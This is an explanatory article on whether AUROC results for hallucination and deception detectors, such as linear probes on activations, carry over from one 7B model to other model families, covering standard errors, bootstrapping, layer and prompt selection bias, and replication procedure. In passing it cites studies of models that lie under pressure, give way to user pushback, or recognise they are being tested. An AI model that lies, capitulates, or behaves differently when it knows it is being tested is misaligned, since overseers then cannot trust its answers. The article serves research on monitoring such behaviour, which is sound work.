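# Does a detection result from one 7-billion-parameter model generalise? Repeating AUROC measurements across model families

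## What does a detection result on one 7-billion-parameter model report?

In research on language models, a detection result measures how well a score separates two kinds of case, such as correct answers from invented ones or honest statements from lies. Researchers compute the score for a set of labelled examples, often a few hundred, and summarise the separation in a single number, usually the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Many do this on one freely downloadable model of about seven billion parameters. Readers then have to decide how far the number applies to other models.

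### Models, parameters and activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, and a "7B" model has roughly seven billion of them. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each text. Each layer produces them as one vector, or list of numbers, per token. The models in the preprint *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) include Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584.

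A model is open-weight when its developer publishes its parameters for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it and record its activations, which the commercial interfaces to closed models do not allow. A model family is a set of models with related design and training that one developer releases under one name, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral AI's Mistral or Google's Gemma. Members of a family differ in size, version, and whether the developer has tuned them to follow instructions.

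Memory is a big reason models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are popular. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits easily on one research GPU. Aiersilan compressed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to four bits per parameter, or about 5 gigabytes each, and ran the entire study on a single 8-gigabyte consumer card in four to eight hours. By contrast, a model of 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory spread over many devices, according to Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*. They also surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much stronger open-weight models were available. The survey is two years old, so the share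 may have changed.

Researchers probably also choose 7B models out of habit. *OpenHalDet*, a preprint by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), lists the models on which well-known hallucination detectors were first tested, and models of about seven billion parameters appear throughout the list. SAPLMA, for instance, was first tested on OPT-6.7B and LLaMA2-7B. People also download models of this size. Li and colleagues recorded 14.2 million monthly downloads for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in May 2026, against fewer than 0.8 million for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. These reasons make a 7B model convenient to study, but they don't make it typical of language models in general.

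### Three kinds of detector

A detector is any rule that gives each example a score meant to be higher when the target property is present. Detectors differ in what they need from the model.

Some detectors use only the model's text. The simplest prompts the model to state its confidence in its own answer and uses that as the score. Others have a second model check the answer. These detectors work on any model, including closed ones.

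A different group uses output probabilities or repeated samples. Perplexity, the standard example, measures how improbable the tokens of an answer were under the model's own probabilities. Self-consistency puts the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree, on the theory that an invented answer changes from one attempt to the next more than a remembered one does. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning before it measures their spread. (Li and colleagues, who sort detectors strictly by access, class plain comparison of sampled texts with the text-only methods, since it requires no probabilities.)

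A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that computes a score from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get the score. The weights are fitted to labelled examples. In Aiersilan's study, each example was a question or other prompt together with an answer from an existing dataset. The model processed both, and the probe took the activation vector at the answer's last token as input. Each dataset supplied up to 400 examples, with 70% used for fitting, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Aiersilan fitted a probe at every layer and reported the best layer. Across three models and four datasets, the linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000.

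A detector with access to activations can still perform poorly. For question answering on Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.81 for SAPLMA, a probe fitted on labels, 0.76 for perplexity and 0.68 for stated confidence. CCS, which also uses activations but looks for a direction of truth without labels, scored 0.56, the lowest of the four. Using labels may also affect how consistent results are across models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a preprint covering 12 models, reports that detectors fitted on labels exceeded 0.90 on every model, while results for perplexity and for directions found without labels varied substantially.

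### AUROC as a count of pairs

Call the examples that have the target property positives and the rest negatives. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this reading to radiologists and gave the counting rule that goes with it. Pair every positive with every negative. A pair earns 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the two tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average:

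AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (positives × negatives)

Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The positives at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three negatives, and the positive at 0.4 outscores the negatives at 0.3 and 0.2. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Hanley and McNeil apply the same method to 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, which one reader rated on a five-point scale of suspicion. The scans form 2,958 pairs with a total of 2,642 points, so the AUROC is 2,642/2,958, or 0.893.

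AUROC is named for the area under a curve, which plots the share of positives scoring above a threshold against the share of negatives scoring above it as the threshold falls. With the six scores above, the curve climbs to two thirds before the first negative crosses the threshold, and to 1 before the second does. The area under the curve is ⅓ × ⅔ + ⅔ × 1, which is again 8/9.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged. This is convenient for comparing models, because probes on Llama and on Qwen produce scores on unrelated scales. The statistician David Hand argued in 2009 that AUROC, taken as a summary of classification performance over all thresholds, does not mean the same thing for every classifier, because the weight it implicitly gives to the two kinds of error depends on the classifier. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011),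 in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, answered with an interpretation that avoids this problem. They also pointed out that Hand's objection does not affect the interpretation of AUROC as a measure of ranking, which is enough for comparing models.

An AUROC of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative, and 0.5 is the value expected from random scores. Below 0.5, negatives tend to outscore positives. A value reliably below 0.5 means the signal is reversed rather than absent. An AUROC of 0.10 shows as strong a signal as one of 0.90, and changing the sign of every score would turn one into the other. But on a new model, finding out whether the sign needs changing takes labelled examples.

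However, a value near 0.5 does not always mean that the model lacks the signal. Aiersilan also tested detectors based on repeated samples, and none scored above 0.541. The datasets supplied a true and a false answer to each question, but these detectors generated fresh answers from the question alone, so their scores could hardly depend on which supplied answer was being judged. Aiersilan attributes the low scores to this mismatch rather than to the methods, and expects the methods to recover much of their reported performance where the model writes the answers itself.

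Finally, the AUROC doesn't specify a threshold, which Flach and colleagues note is needed to turn a score into a decision. In the small example, a threshold of 0.5 finds two of the three positives and raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.65 finds the same two with no false alarms. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases, so it doesn't show on its own whether any threshold makes a detector good enough for practical use.

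### A running example

In an invented example, a team instructs an open-weight 7B model to lie in some of its answers and fits a linear probe to its activations. The team then tests the probe on 50 lies and 50 honest answers that were not used to fit it, and gets an AUROC of 0.90. These answers form 2,500 pairs of one lie and one honest answer, and an AUROC of 0.90 means that, ignoring ties, the probe gives the lie the higher score in 2,250 of them. The 7B model is the discovery model, the one on which the team first found the result.

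An AUROC of 0.90 is different from classifying 90% of answers correctly. Aiersilan's linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.914 but an accuracy of 82.5% at its standard threshold. The 0.90 figure depends on the model, the layer, the labels, the fitting procedure and the hundred test answers. Another hundred answers from the same source would give a somewhat different value because of sampling error. The type of task can change the value far more. Li and colleagues fitted SAPLMA separately for each dataset on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was 0.67 for summaries and 0.93 for tasks in which the model calls software tools.

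### Four meanings of "it generalises"

If the team now writes that its result generalises, it may mean that the result holds on new data for the same model. Testing this involves keeping the probe's weights fixed and changing the questions, which is direct transfer across datasets. Even this test is demanding. The preprint *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) compared a detector combining several signals with rival methods, on data like that used for its development and on other data. When the questions came with a source passage, the combined detector significantly outperformed its rivals on all four test sets. Without the passage, its lead was significant only on the familiar kind of data, and on TriviaQA, one of the three unfamiliar sets, methods based on repeated samples beat it by 0.046. Aiersilan trained and tested every probe on the same dataset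 and names transfer between datasets as a next step, so the AUROCs close to 1 in that study don't show whether the probes generalise even in this narrow sense.

The team may instead mean that the method works in other families after refitting. The team would collect activations from a Mistral or a Gemma model, fit a new probe and compute a new AUROC. Cross-model replication tests this claim by running the same procedure on another model and refitting the detector wherever it needs fitting. In the preprint *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), two baseline probes each gave values that differed by at most 0.011 across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on any of three datasets. Results do not always agree this closely. In the question-answering results of Li and colleagues, SAPLMA scored 0.81 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but a probe trained to approximate semantic entropy scored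 0.81 on the Llama model and 0.65 on the Qwen one. A successful replication shows that the procedure also finds a usable signal in the new model, but not that the two models represent lying in the same way, since each probe has its own weights.

Direct transfer means applying a detector to other model families without refitting it. For a detector with nothing to fit, such as stated confidence, this is the same as repeating the method on each new model. For a probe, the difference is large. A probe fitted to Llama-3.1-8B has one weight for each of 4,096 activations, so it cannot be applied to the 3,584 activations of Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B also has vectors of 4,096 numbers, but the two developers trained their networks separately, so there is no reason to expect the hundredth number to play the same role in both. Transferring the probe would first require a mapping from one set of activations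 to the other, and the result would then depend on that mapping too.

The claim may instead concern larger models, which is a separate question because size can vary within a family. The preprint *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), on models' recognition that they are being tested, found a weak trend across 37 open models, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning made a similar or larger difference, between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. AUROC also does not always rise with size. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a preprint on models that give way when a user pushes back, tested eight Llama and Qwen models. Only the three with at least 7 billion parameters met its standard for a usable signal, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.720, lower than the 7-billion-parameter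 Qwen model's 0.778. If the team in the running example tested a 14B Qwen model after its 7B Llama model and found a lower AUROC, it could not tell whether the family or the size was responsible.

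## How far can the AUROC move without changing the model?

Suppose the team in the running example repeats its procedure on a second model and gets an AUROC of 0.82 instead of 0.90. Before looking for an explanation in the second model, the team should find out how much the AUROC would change if it reran the study on the first. New test answers, a different data split or reworded training prompts can each change the AUROC, in some published cases by much more than this 0.08 difference.

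### The standard error

The standard error (SE) measures how much an AUROC would typically vary from one sample of test examples to the next. Hanley and McNeil give this formula for it:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (P × N) )

A is the AUROC, P the number of positives and N the number of negatives. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both outscore a randomly chosen negative, and Q₂ is the probability that a randomly chosen positive outscores two randomly chosen negatives. The formula includes them because the pairs share examples. If one lie gets an unusually low score, most of the 50 pairs that contain it will be in the wrong order, so 2,500 pairs carry much less information than 2,500 independent comparisons would.

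Anyone with the individual scores can count Q₁ and Q₂ directly. For papers that report only the AUROC and the class sizes, the usual approximations are Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). In the running example, A is 0.90, so Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The part in square brackets is then 0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426, or 2.58. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.032. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of A, from 0.84 to 0.96. Four times as many examples would halve the standard error to 0.016.

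The size of the smaller class matters more than the total. With 10 positives and 190 negatives, the team would have twice as many examples, but the standard error would double to 0.066. The approximations also assume that the positives' scores are more spread out than the negatives', so with 190 positives and 10 negatives the formula would give only 0.033. Which class a study calls positive is often arbitrary, so the result for an imbalanced test set is only a rough guide.

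The approximation is good enough for most purposes. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it on 40 real datasets with DeLong's method, which uses the individual scores, and found close agreement. The two datasets with the largest disagreement had the fewest positives, eight and sixteen. The symmetrical interval is less reliable. Simulations in *Resolving power* (2023) show that it becomes less accurate as the AUROC rises, and with a standard error of 0.066 it would run from 0.77 to 1.03, which exceeds the maximum possible AUROC of 1.

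To compare two models tested on independent examples, the team squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. A second model with an AUROC of 0.82 on 50 lies and 50 honest answers has a standard error of 0.042, so the standard error of the difference is 0.053. The difference of 0.08 between the two AUROCs is only 1.5 times its standard error, so sampling error alone could easily produce it. The second AUROC would have to be about 0.79 or lower for the difference to pass the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

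The comparison is more precise if both models process the same texts, because texts that are hard to classify in one model are often hard in the other, so the errors partly cancel. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to correct the standard error for this correlation. For two AUROCs of 0.90 whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.045 to 0.032. The gain is probably smaller when each model writes its own answers, because the two test sets then share only the questions.

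### The bootstrap and shared questions

The bootstrap estimates the interval without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. The team draws 50 lies at random from the 50 in its test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It does the same with the honest answers and recomputes the AUROC. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval, which cannot extend above 1. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) points out that such an interval doesn't account for disagreement between annotators about the labels. It also doesn't account for the variation that would come from fitting the probe to other training data, unless the team refits the probe each time.

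The basic versions of both methods assume that the examples are independent. This assumption can fail in medical research when several lesions come from one patient, and *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley–McNeil formula may then understate the uncertainty. The same can happen in hallucination studies when a test set includes several answers to one question. For example, a test set might have 500 answers, ten to each of 50 questions, with equal classes and an AUROC of 0.90. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.014. If all ten answers to a question had the same label and score, the 500 answers would contain no more information than 50, and the standard error would be 0.046. Real data fall somewhere in between. Resampling whole questions, each with all its answers, allows the bootstrap to reproduce this dependence.

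The preprint *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) generated ten answers per question and repeated every evaluation on five random divisions of the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on NQ-Open, its own detector had an average AUROC of 0.793, with a standard deviation of 0.052 across the five divisions. The test sets contained only about 280 correct answers. If these answers had been independent, the formula would give a standard error of at most 0.016. Some of the extra variation must come from refitting the detector each time, but much of it is probably due to several answers sharing the same question. On TriviaQA, which has nearly 10,000 questions, the standard deviation was 0.001.

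### A ranking based on 17 correct answers

The preprint *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) audited four hallucination detectors on two compressed 3-billion-parameter models. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions from memory. One detector, the token margin, uses the model's output probabilities, and the other three use five further samples per question. The 95% intervals come from a bootstrap.

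| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between samples | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction between samples) | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Word overlap ranked first on Llama and third on Qwen, while semantic entropy went from last to first. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.80, and the abstract concludes that the ranking "actively inverts". The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Llama answered 12 questions correctly and Qwen 5, so the intervals are between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. Each of Qwen's five correct answers appears in a fifth of the pairs used to compute AUROC, so a change in one answer's score could move an AUROC by up to 0.20. The four detectors'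 AUROCs on Qwen differ by at most 0.036. Two random orders of four detectors also have a rank correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. Mittal and Mittal list the small number of correct answers as a limitation and describe their result as a counterexample rather than a general finding.

The evidence that the AUROCs differ in level is somewhat better. The token margin's AUROC rises from 0.718 to 0.887, a difference of a little over two standard errors, judging by the widths of the intervals. That is suggestive, but it is the most favourable of four comparisons.

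The audit also suggests that poor labels can lower the AUROC. On TruthfulQA, Mittal and Mittal labelled answers automatically by their word overlap with the multiple-choice options, and all four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on both models. The procedure marked about 60% of answers as correct, although published accuracies for models of this size are below 30%. Mittal and Mittal attribute the low AUROCs to the labels, which is plausible, but they did not relabel the answers to check. If a team had used good labels on one model and these labels on another, it might have concluded that the second model lacked the signal.

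### Rerunning HARP

HARP is a hallucination detector published in 2026. It takes the activations of a model's last layer, keeps 256 directions derived from the matrix that turns activations into token probabilities, and scores each token with a small neural network. An answer's score is its highest token score. Sharma and colleagues ran the developers' released code on the same two models, but generated their own answers and labelled them by nearly the same rules. The table gives the published AUROCs and the averages of five reruns.

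| Model and dataset | Published | Rerun, split by answer | Rerun, split by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ-Open | 0.840 | 0.810 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.881 | 0.852 | 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | 0.884 | 0.918 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 0.894 | 0.866 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.885 | 0.848 | 0.796 |
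| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.929 | 0.881 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.750 |

The first two columns of figures use the same code and data-splitting method. On Qwen they differ by up to 0.034, with three reruns lower and one higher. On Llama all four reruns are lower, by 0.031 on average, and Sharma and colleagues have not found the cause. Even differences of this size can change a comparison between model families. On TriviaQA, HARP works equally well on both models according to the published values, but Qwen is ahead by 0.044 in the reruns.

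The last column shows a much larger effect. The released code assigns individual answers at random to training (75%) or testing (25%). With ten answers per question, the chance that a question has answers in both sets is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or about 94%. A detector can then do well on the test answers partly by recognising questions from training. When Sharma and colleagues kept all the answers to a question together, HARP's AUROC fell by 3.75 to 13.30 points (one point is 0.01). A team that repeated HARP on a new model, splitting the data by question, could easily mistake this drop from the published results for a weakness of the new model.

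The faulty split raises some detectors' scores more than others. On Qwen2.5-7B and TyDiQA, HARP scored 0.918 and another detector, ACT-ViT, scored 0.868 when the data were divided by answer. When the data were divided by question, HARP fell to 0.799 and ACT-ViT to 0.828, which put ACT-ViT ahead.

### Choosing the best layer

Probe studies usually fit a probe at many layers and report the best one. If a team chooses among 32 layers by their AUROC on the test answers, the best layer's AUROC will tend to be too high, partly by chance. Suppose the probe at every layer has a true AUROC of 0.90 and a standard error of 0.032. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 would average 0.97, about two standard errors too high. In practice the errors are strongly correlated, because every probe scores the same answers and neighbouring layers have similar activations. With a correlation of 0.9,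 the best layer would average about 0.92. A second team that chose its layer on separate data would get 0.90 on average from an equally good model, so the signal would appear weaker.

The bias from choosing a layer on test data varies a lot in size. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a preprint on models of brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the best result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. For language models, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found a difference in accuracy of only 0.001 to 0.019 across its tasks. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which had thousands of held-out examples, the AUROC at the layer used was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept, so picking the best layer could have added very little, though it could add more in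 a study with only a hundred test answers.

The best layer is uncertain too. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) randomly split 444 programming tasks 50 times, each time choosing a layer by cross-validation within the training part and testing it once on the rest. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 was chosen 13 times, and six other layers shared the remaining 21. If a signal seems to peak at layer 29 in one model and at layer 33 in another, that may therefore be very weak evidence that the models differ.

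A simpler safeguard is to choose the layer using only the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses from all 32 layers this way and keeps matched pairs of examples together during cross-validation. But the main results of *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) still use the layer with the highest held-out AUROC for each model and writing style, although the preprint also reports results under stricter rules.

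### Changing the training prompt

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes for deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. To train a probe, they gave the model a factual statement twice, once after a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) to be honest and once after a prompt to be deceptive. The probe was trained to distinguish the two cases from the model's activations. They then tested its direct transfer to quite different datasets, in which the model had lied or been honest in realistic scenarios.

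The study trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among these choices, attributed 70.6% to the prompts, 2.7% to the layer, 2.5% to the facts and 0.6% to the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on the range of options tested. The study used 57 pairs of prompts, including seven controls about non-deceptive behaviour, but only three layers on Gemma. A wider range of layers might have increased the layer's share.

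The choice of training prompts can greatly affect a single result. In one dataset, which tests whether a model under pressure lies about facts it knows, the probe trained with the standard prompts had an AUROC of 0.374. Because this is below 0.5, the signal appears reversed if the result is taken at face value. A probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697 on the same model and data. If one team had used the standard prompts on Gemma and another the pressure prompts on Llama, they might well have reported that the signal changes direction between families.

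Picking the best prompt after seeing the test results creates the same bias as picking the best layer that way. Across ten datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, a single probe chosen on separate validation data averaged 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.797. To check how much this bias mattered, Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other. The chosen probe ranked first again on the second half in 45% of cases. For the dataset where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, they chose the same probe in nine of ten repetitions, so that improvement is unlikely to be luck.

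### Changing the mix of tasks

Many benchmarks combine several tasks and report one AUROC for the whole collection. This AUROC includes pairs of a wrong answer from one task and a correct answer from another, so it depends on the proportion of each task in the collection.

Suppose two tasks are equally common and half the answers in each are wrong. Detector A ranks the answers perfectly within each task, but scores every answer in the second task higher than any answer in the first. Half of all pairs of one wrong and one correct answer come from a single task, and A orders them all correctly. In the other half, A is right only when the wrong answer comes from the second task, which is half the time. Its overall AUROC is 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75. Detector B, with an AUROC of 0.80 both within and across tasks, scores higher on the combined data even though it is worse at each task.

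In the preprint *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) looked for such cases in real data. They used 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four tasks, with scores from 35 uncertainty methods. On the half of the data reserved for confirmation, one method had the higher AUROC on all four tasks in 239 of the 595 possible comparisons. In 66 of those 239, some mix of the tasks reversed the order. One method led another by at least 0.087 on every task and by 0.151 when the tasks had equal weight, but trailed by 0.123 under a different mix. All 66 reversals disappeared after the researchers converted the scores to ranks within each task, using the other half of the data to set the conversion.

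The search tried every possible mix to find a reversal, so the 66 cases show that reversals can happen but don't measure how often they happen on ordinary benchmarks. The reversals also depend on how answers are labelled. Of the 62 found in the first half of the data, only 13 persisted in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer.

The study only compares methods on a single model, because different models get different questions wrong. This also complicates replication across models. Suppose two models answer the same questions, but one makes most of its mistakes in arithmetic while the other makes them evenly across tasks. A detector that gives high scores to all arithmetic answers would have a high AUROC on the first model and one near 0.5 on the second. Computing the AUROC separately for each task and then averaging removes the comparisons between answers from different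 tasks, which cause this problem.

When Sharma and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, HARP's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA fell from 0.775 to 0.678. This suggests that part of HARP's apparent success came from identifying questions the model tends to get wrong.

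## What counts as repeating the result on another model?

The team in the running example wants to know whether its result holds on a second model. It can keep the rules it used on the first model to generate answers, label them, train the probe and choose a layer. The second model will write different answers, so the team will need new labels, new probe weights and perhaps a different layer.

| Kept from the first study | Redone on the new model |
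|---|---|
| Questions and prompts | Answers |
| Labelling rule | Labels |
| Type of detector and fitting procedure | Weights |
| Rule for choosing a layer | Layer |
| Success criterion and direction of the score | AUROC on the test answers |

### The procedure

The team should write down everything in the left-hand column before it runs the new model, and make sure that it has a result to repeat. Sadasivan (2026), in the preprint *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, fitted a linear probe to Gemma 4 E2B to predict whether the model had answered a question about French cooking correctly. The AUROC was 0.683 in cross-validation on 100 answers, but at most 0.516 on answers to 193 new questions. Sadasivan then tried a second model, but had no positive result to replicate.

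The new model gets the same questions with the same wording, apart from differences in chat format, and writes its own answers. The team then applies its labelling rule to these answers. Reusing the first model's labels would invalidate the test. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, two models answered the same 1,500 test questions from memory. Qwen3.5-9B got 29% right and Gemma 4 E4B about 9%, so Qwen's labels would be wrong for at least a fifth of Gemma's answers. Suppose Qwen correctly answered every question that Gemma answered correctly. A detector that identified Gemma's correct answers perfectly would have an AUROC of only about 0.65 against Qwen's labels, because it would give low scores to more than two thirds of the answers labelled correct.

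For the team, this means checking whether the new model lied, because some models may ignore an instruction to lie. Honest answers given despite the instruction belong with the other honest answers. Studies like Aiersilan's instead take true and false answers from an existing dataset, so a replication can use the same answers and labels. Such a replication tests whether the model's activations separate true text from false text, not whether they reveal the model's own mistakes.

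Next, the team fits new weights to the new model's training answers, using the same number of examples and the same fitting options as before. It chooses the layer by AUROC on validation answers rather than copying the layer number from the first model, because the two models may have different numbers of layers.

Finally, the team computes the AUROC once on the test answers, because changing the prompts and keeping the better of two results would bias it upwards.

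### Why copying the weights fails

If the two models' activation vectors differ in length, the team cannot apply its old probe to the new model and has to fit a new one. Even when the lengths match, the old probe can fail, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model's activation vectors contain just two numbers. The first is 1 when the model lies and 0 when it is honest, and the second depends on the topic. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives every lie a score of 1 and every honest answer a score of 0, so its AUROC is 1. Swapping the two numbers throughout the network, along with the parameters that act on them, doesn't change the text it produces, but the old probe's score now depends only on the topic. If the lies and the honest answers cover the same topics, its AUROC is 0.5. Refitting the probe gives the weights (0, 1) and brings the AUROC back to 1.

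Separately trained networks differ by much more than a swap. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few learned patterns called features. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026, preprint) points out that a feature's number in one autoencoder has no meaning in another that was fitted separately. The preprint also shows how sensitive such tools are to their input. An autoencoder made for GPT-2 small expects activation vectors with their mean subtracted. On the same model and layer, it left 14% of the variance in the activations unexplained with this step and 101% without it, which is worse than predicting the average every time.

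If a probe fails when copied to another model without refitting, that is only weak evidence that the new model lacks the signal. If a refitted probe has an AUROC of 0.88 on the new model and the copied probe has 0.52, the result has been repeated, and the lower score only shows that the copied weights don't suit the new activations. It would be more impressive if the copied probe worked, because that would suggest that the two models represent lying in a similar way. A team would need a probe that transfers directly mainly for models for which it had no labelled answers.

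### An example: from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma 4 E4B

*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* is a good example of the full procedure. Its detector for Qwen3.5-9B combines four kinds of signal: activations at one layer, token probabilities, each layer's contribution to the activations, and attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones). The researchers trained a small network on each of the 15 possible combinations of these signals and used validation data to decide which networks to merge.

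The researchers then repeated the experiment on Gemma 4 E4B, which differs from the Qwen model in size and design. They kept the same datasets, splits, labelling rule, 15 combinations and selection rule. Gemma generated new answers, and the researchers labelled them, refitted the networks, and used validation data to choose the layer and networks again. The table gives AUROCs on the main test set, with and without a source passage accompanying the question.

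| Detector | Qwen, no passage | Gemma, no passage | Qwen, with passage | Gemma, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined detector | 0.839 | 0.936 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| SAPLMA | 0.795 | 0.929 | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.339 | 0.773 | 0.595 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | 0.805 | 0.199 | 0.699 | 0.390 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.433 | 0.789 | 0.649 |

With a passage, the combined detector's AUROC hardly changed. Without one, it rose by 0.097, about five times the standard error of the difference, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Gemma may have a stronger internal signal, but the rise could also come from refusals. When sampled repeatedly, Gemma often gave the same refusal, and the labelling rule counts refusals as wrong answers, so a detector that recognises refusals would rank many wrong answers correctly. SAPLMA's AUROC rose even more,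 which fits the refusal explanation, though the preprint doesn't test it.

The detectors based on repeated samples did much worse on Gemma. For two thirds of the questions, all of Gemma's samples had the same meaning, and Gemma was wrong more often on these questions than on the rest, so agreement between samples was no longer a sign of a correct answer. The researchers conclude that detectors using internal states remain strong on both models while those using behaviour do not. The semantic entropy probe is an exception. It uses internal states but still fell to 0.433, probably because it is trained to predict semantic entropy rather than correctness.

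Some of the preprint's other findings held only in part. The combined detector had the highest AUROC in seven of eight comparisons on Qwen and five of eight on Gemma. In the other three Gemma comparisons, it trailed by at most 0.014. For questions with a passage, the ten best combinations on Qwen all included a network trained on answers given without a passage, but nine of the ten best on Gemma did not.

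Whether the study "replicated" depends on which claim is being tested. The claim that activations reveal which answers are correct held up well. The claim that the combined detector beats its rivals held up less well, and the claim that answers given without a passage add useful information did not hold up. A team should decide which claim it is testing before it sees the results.

### Failed and uninformative replications

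A replication fails if the data could have shown the effect and did not. If there were too few suitable cases to show it, the replication is uninformative.

Sadasivan required an AUROC of at least 0.63 for the cooking probe to pass. The best AUROC on the second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, was 0.519, which Sadasivan counts as another failure. However, SmolLM2 answered only 9 of the 193 new questions correctly, so the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.10 and an interval from 0.32 to 0.71. That interval includes both 0.63 and the 0.683 from cross-validation on Gemma. Gemma answered 55 of the 193 correctly, so the interval around its AUROC of 0.516 is narrower, from 0.43 to 0.61, and excludes 0.63. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the probe failed on Gemma, but hardly any evidence about whether it failed on SmolLM2.

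Too few positives can also produce an apparent success. Sadasivan also required that, with the probe's help, the model assert wrong answers less often than correct ones, by at least 0.15. SmolLM2 met this criterion at two thresholds. Sadasivan reasonably dismisses these results as a product of the small number of correct answers, but that small number also makes the AUROC uninformative.

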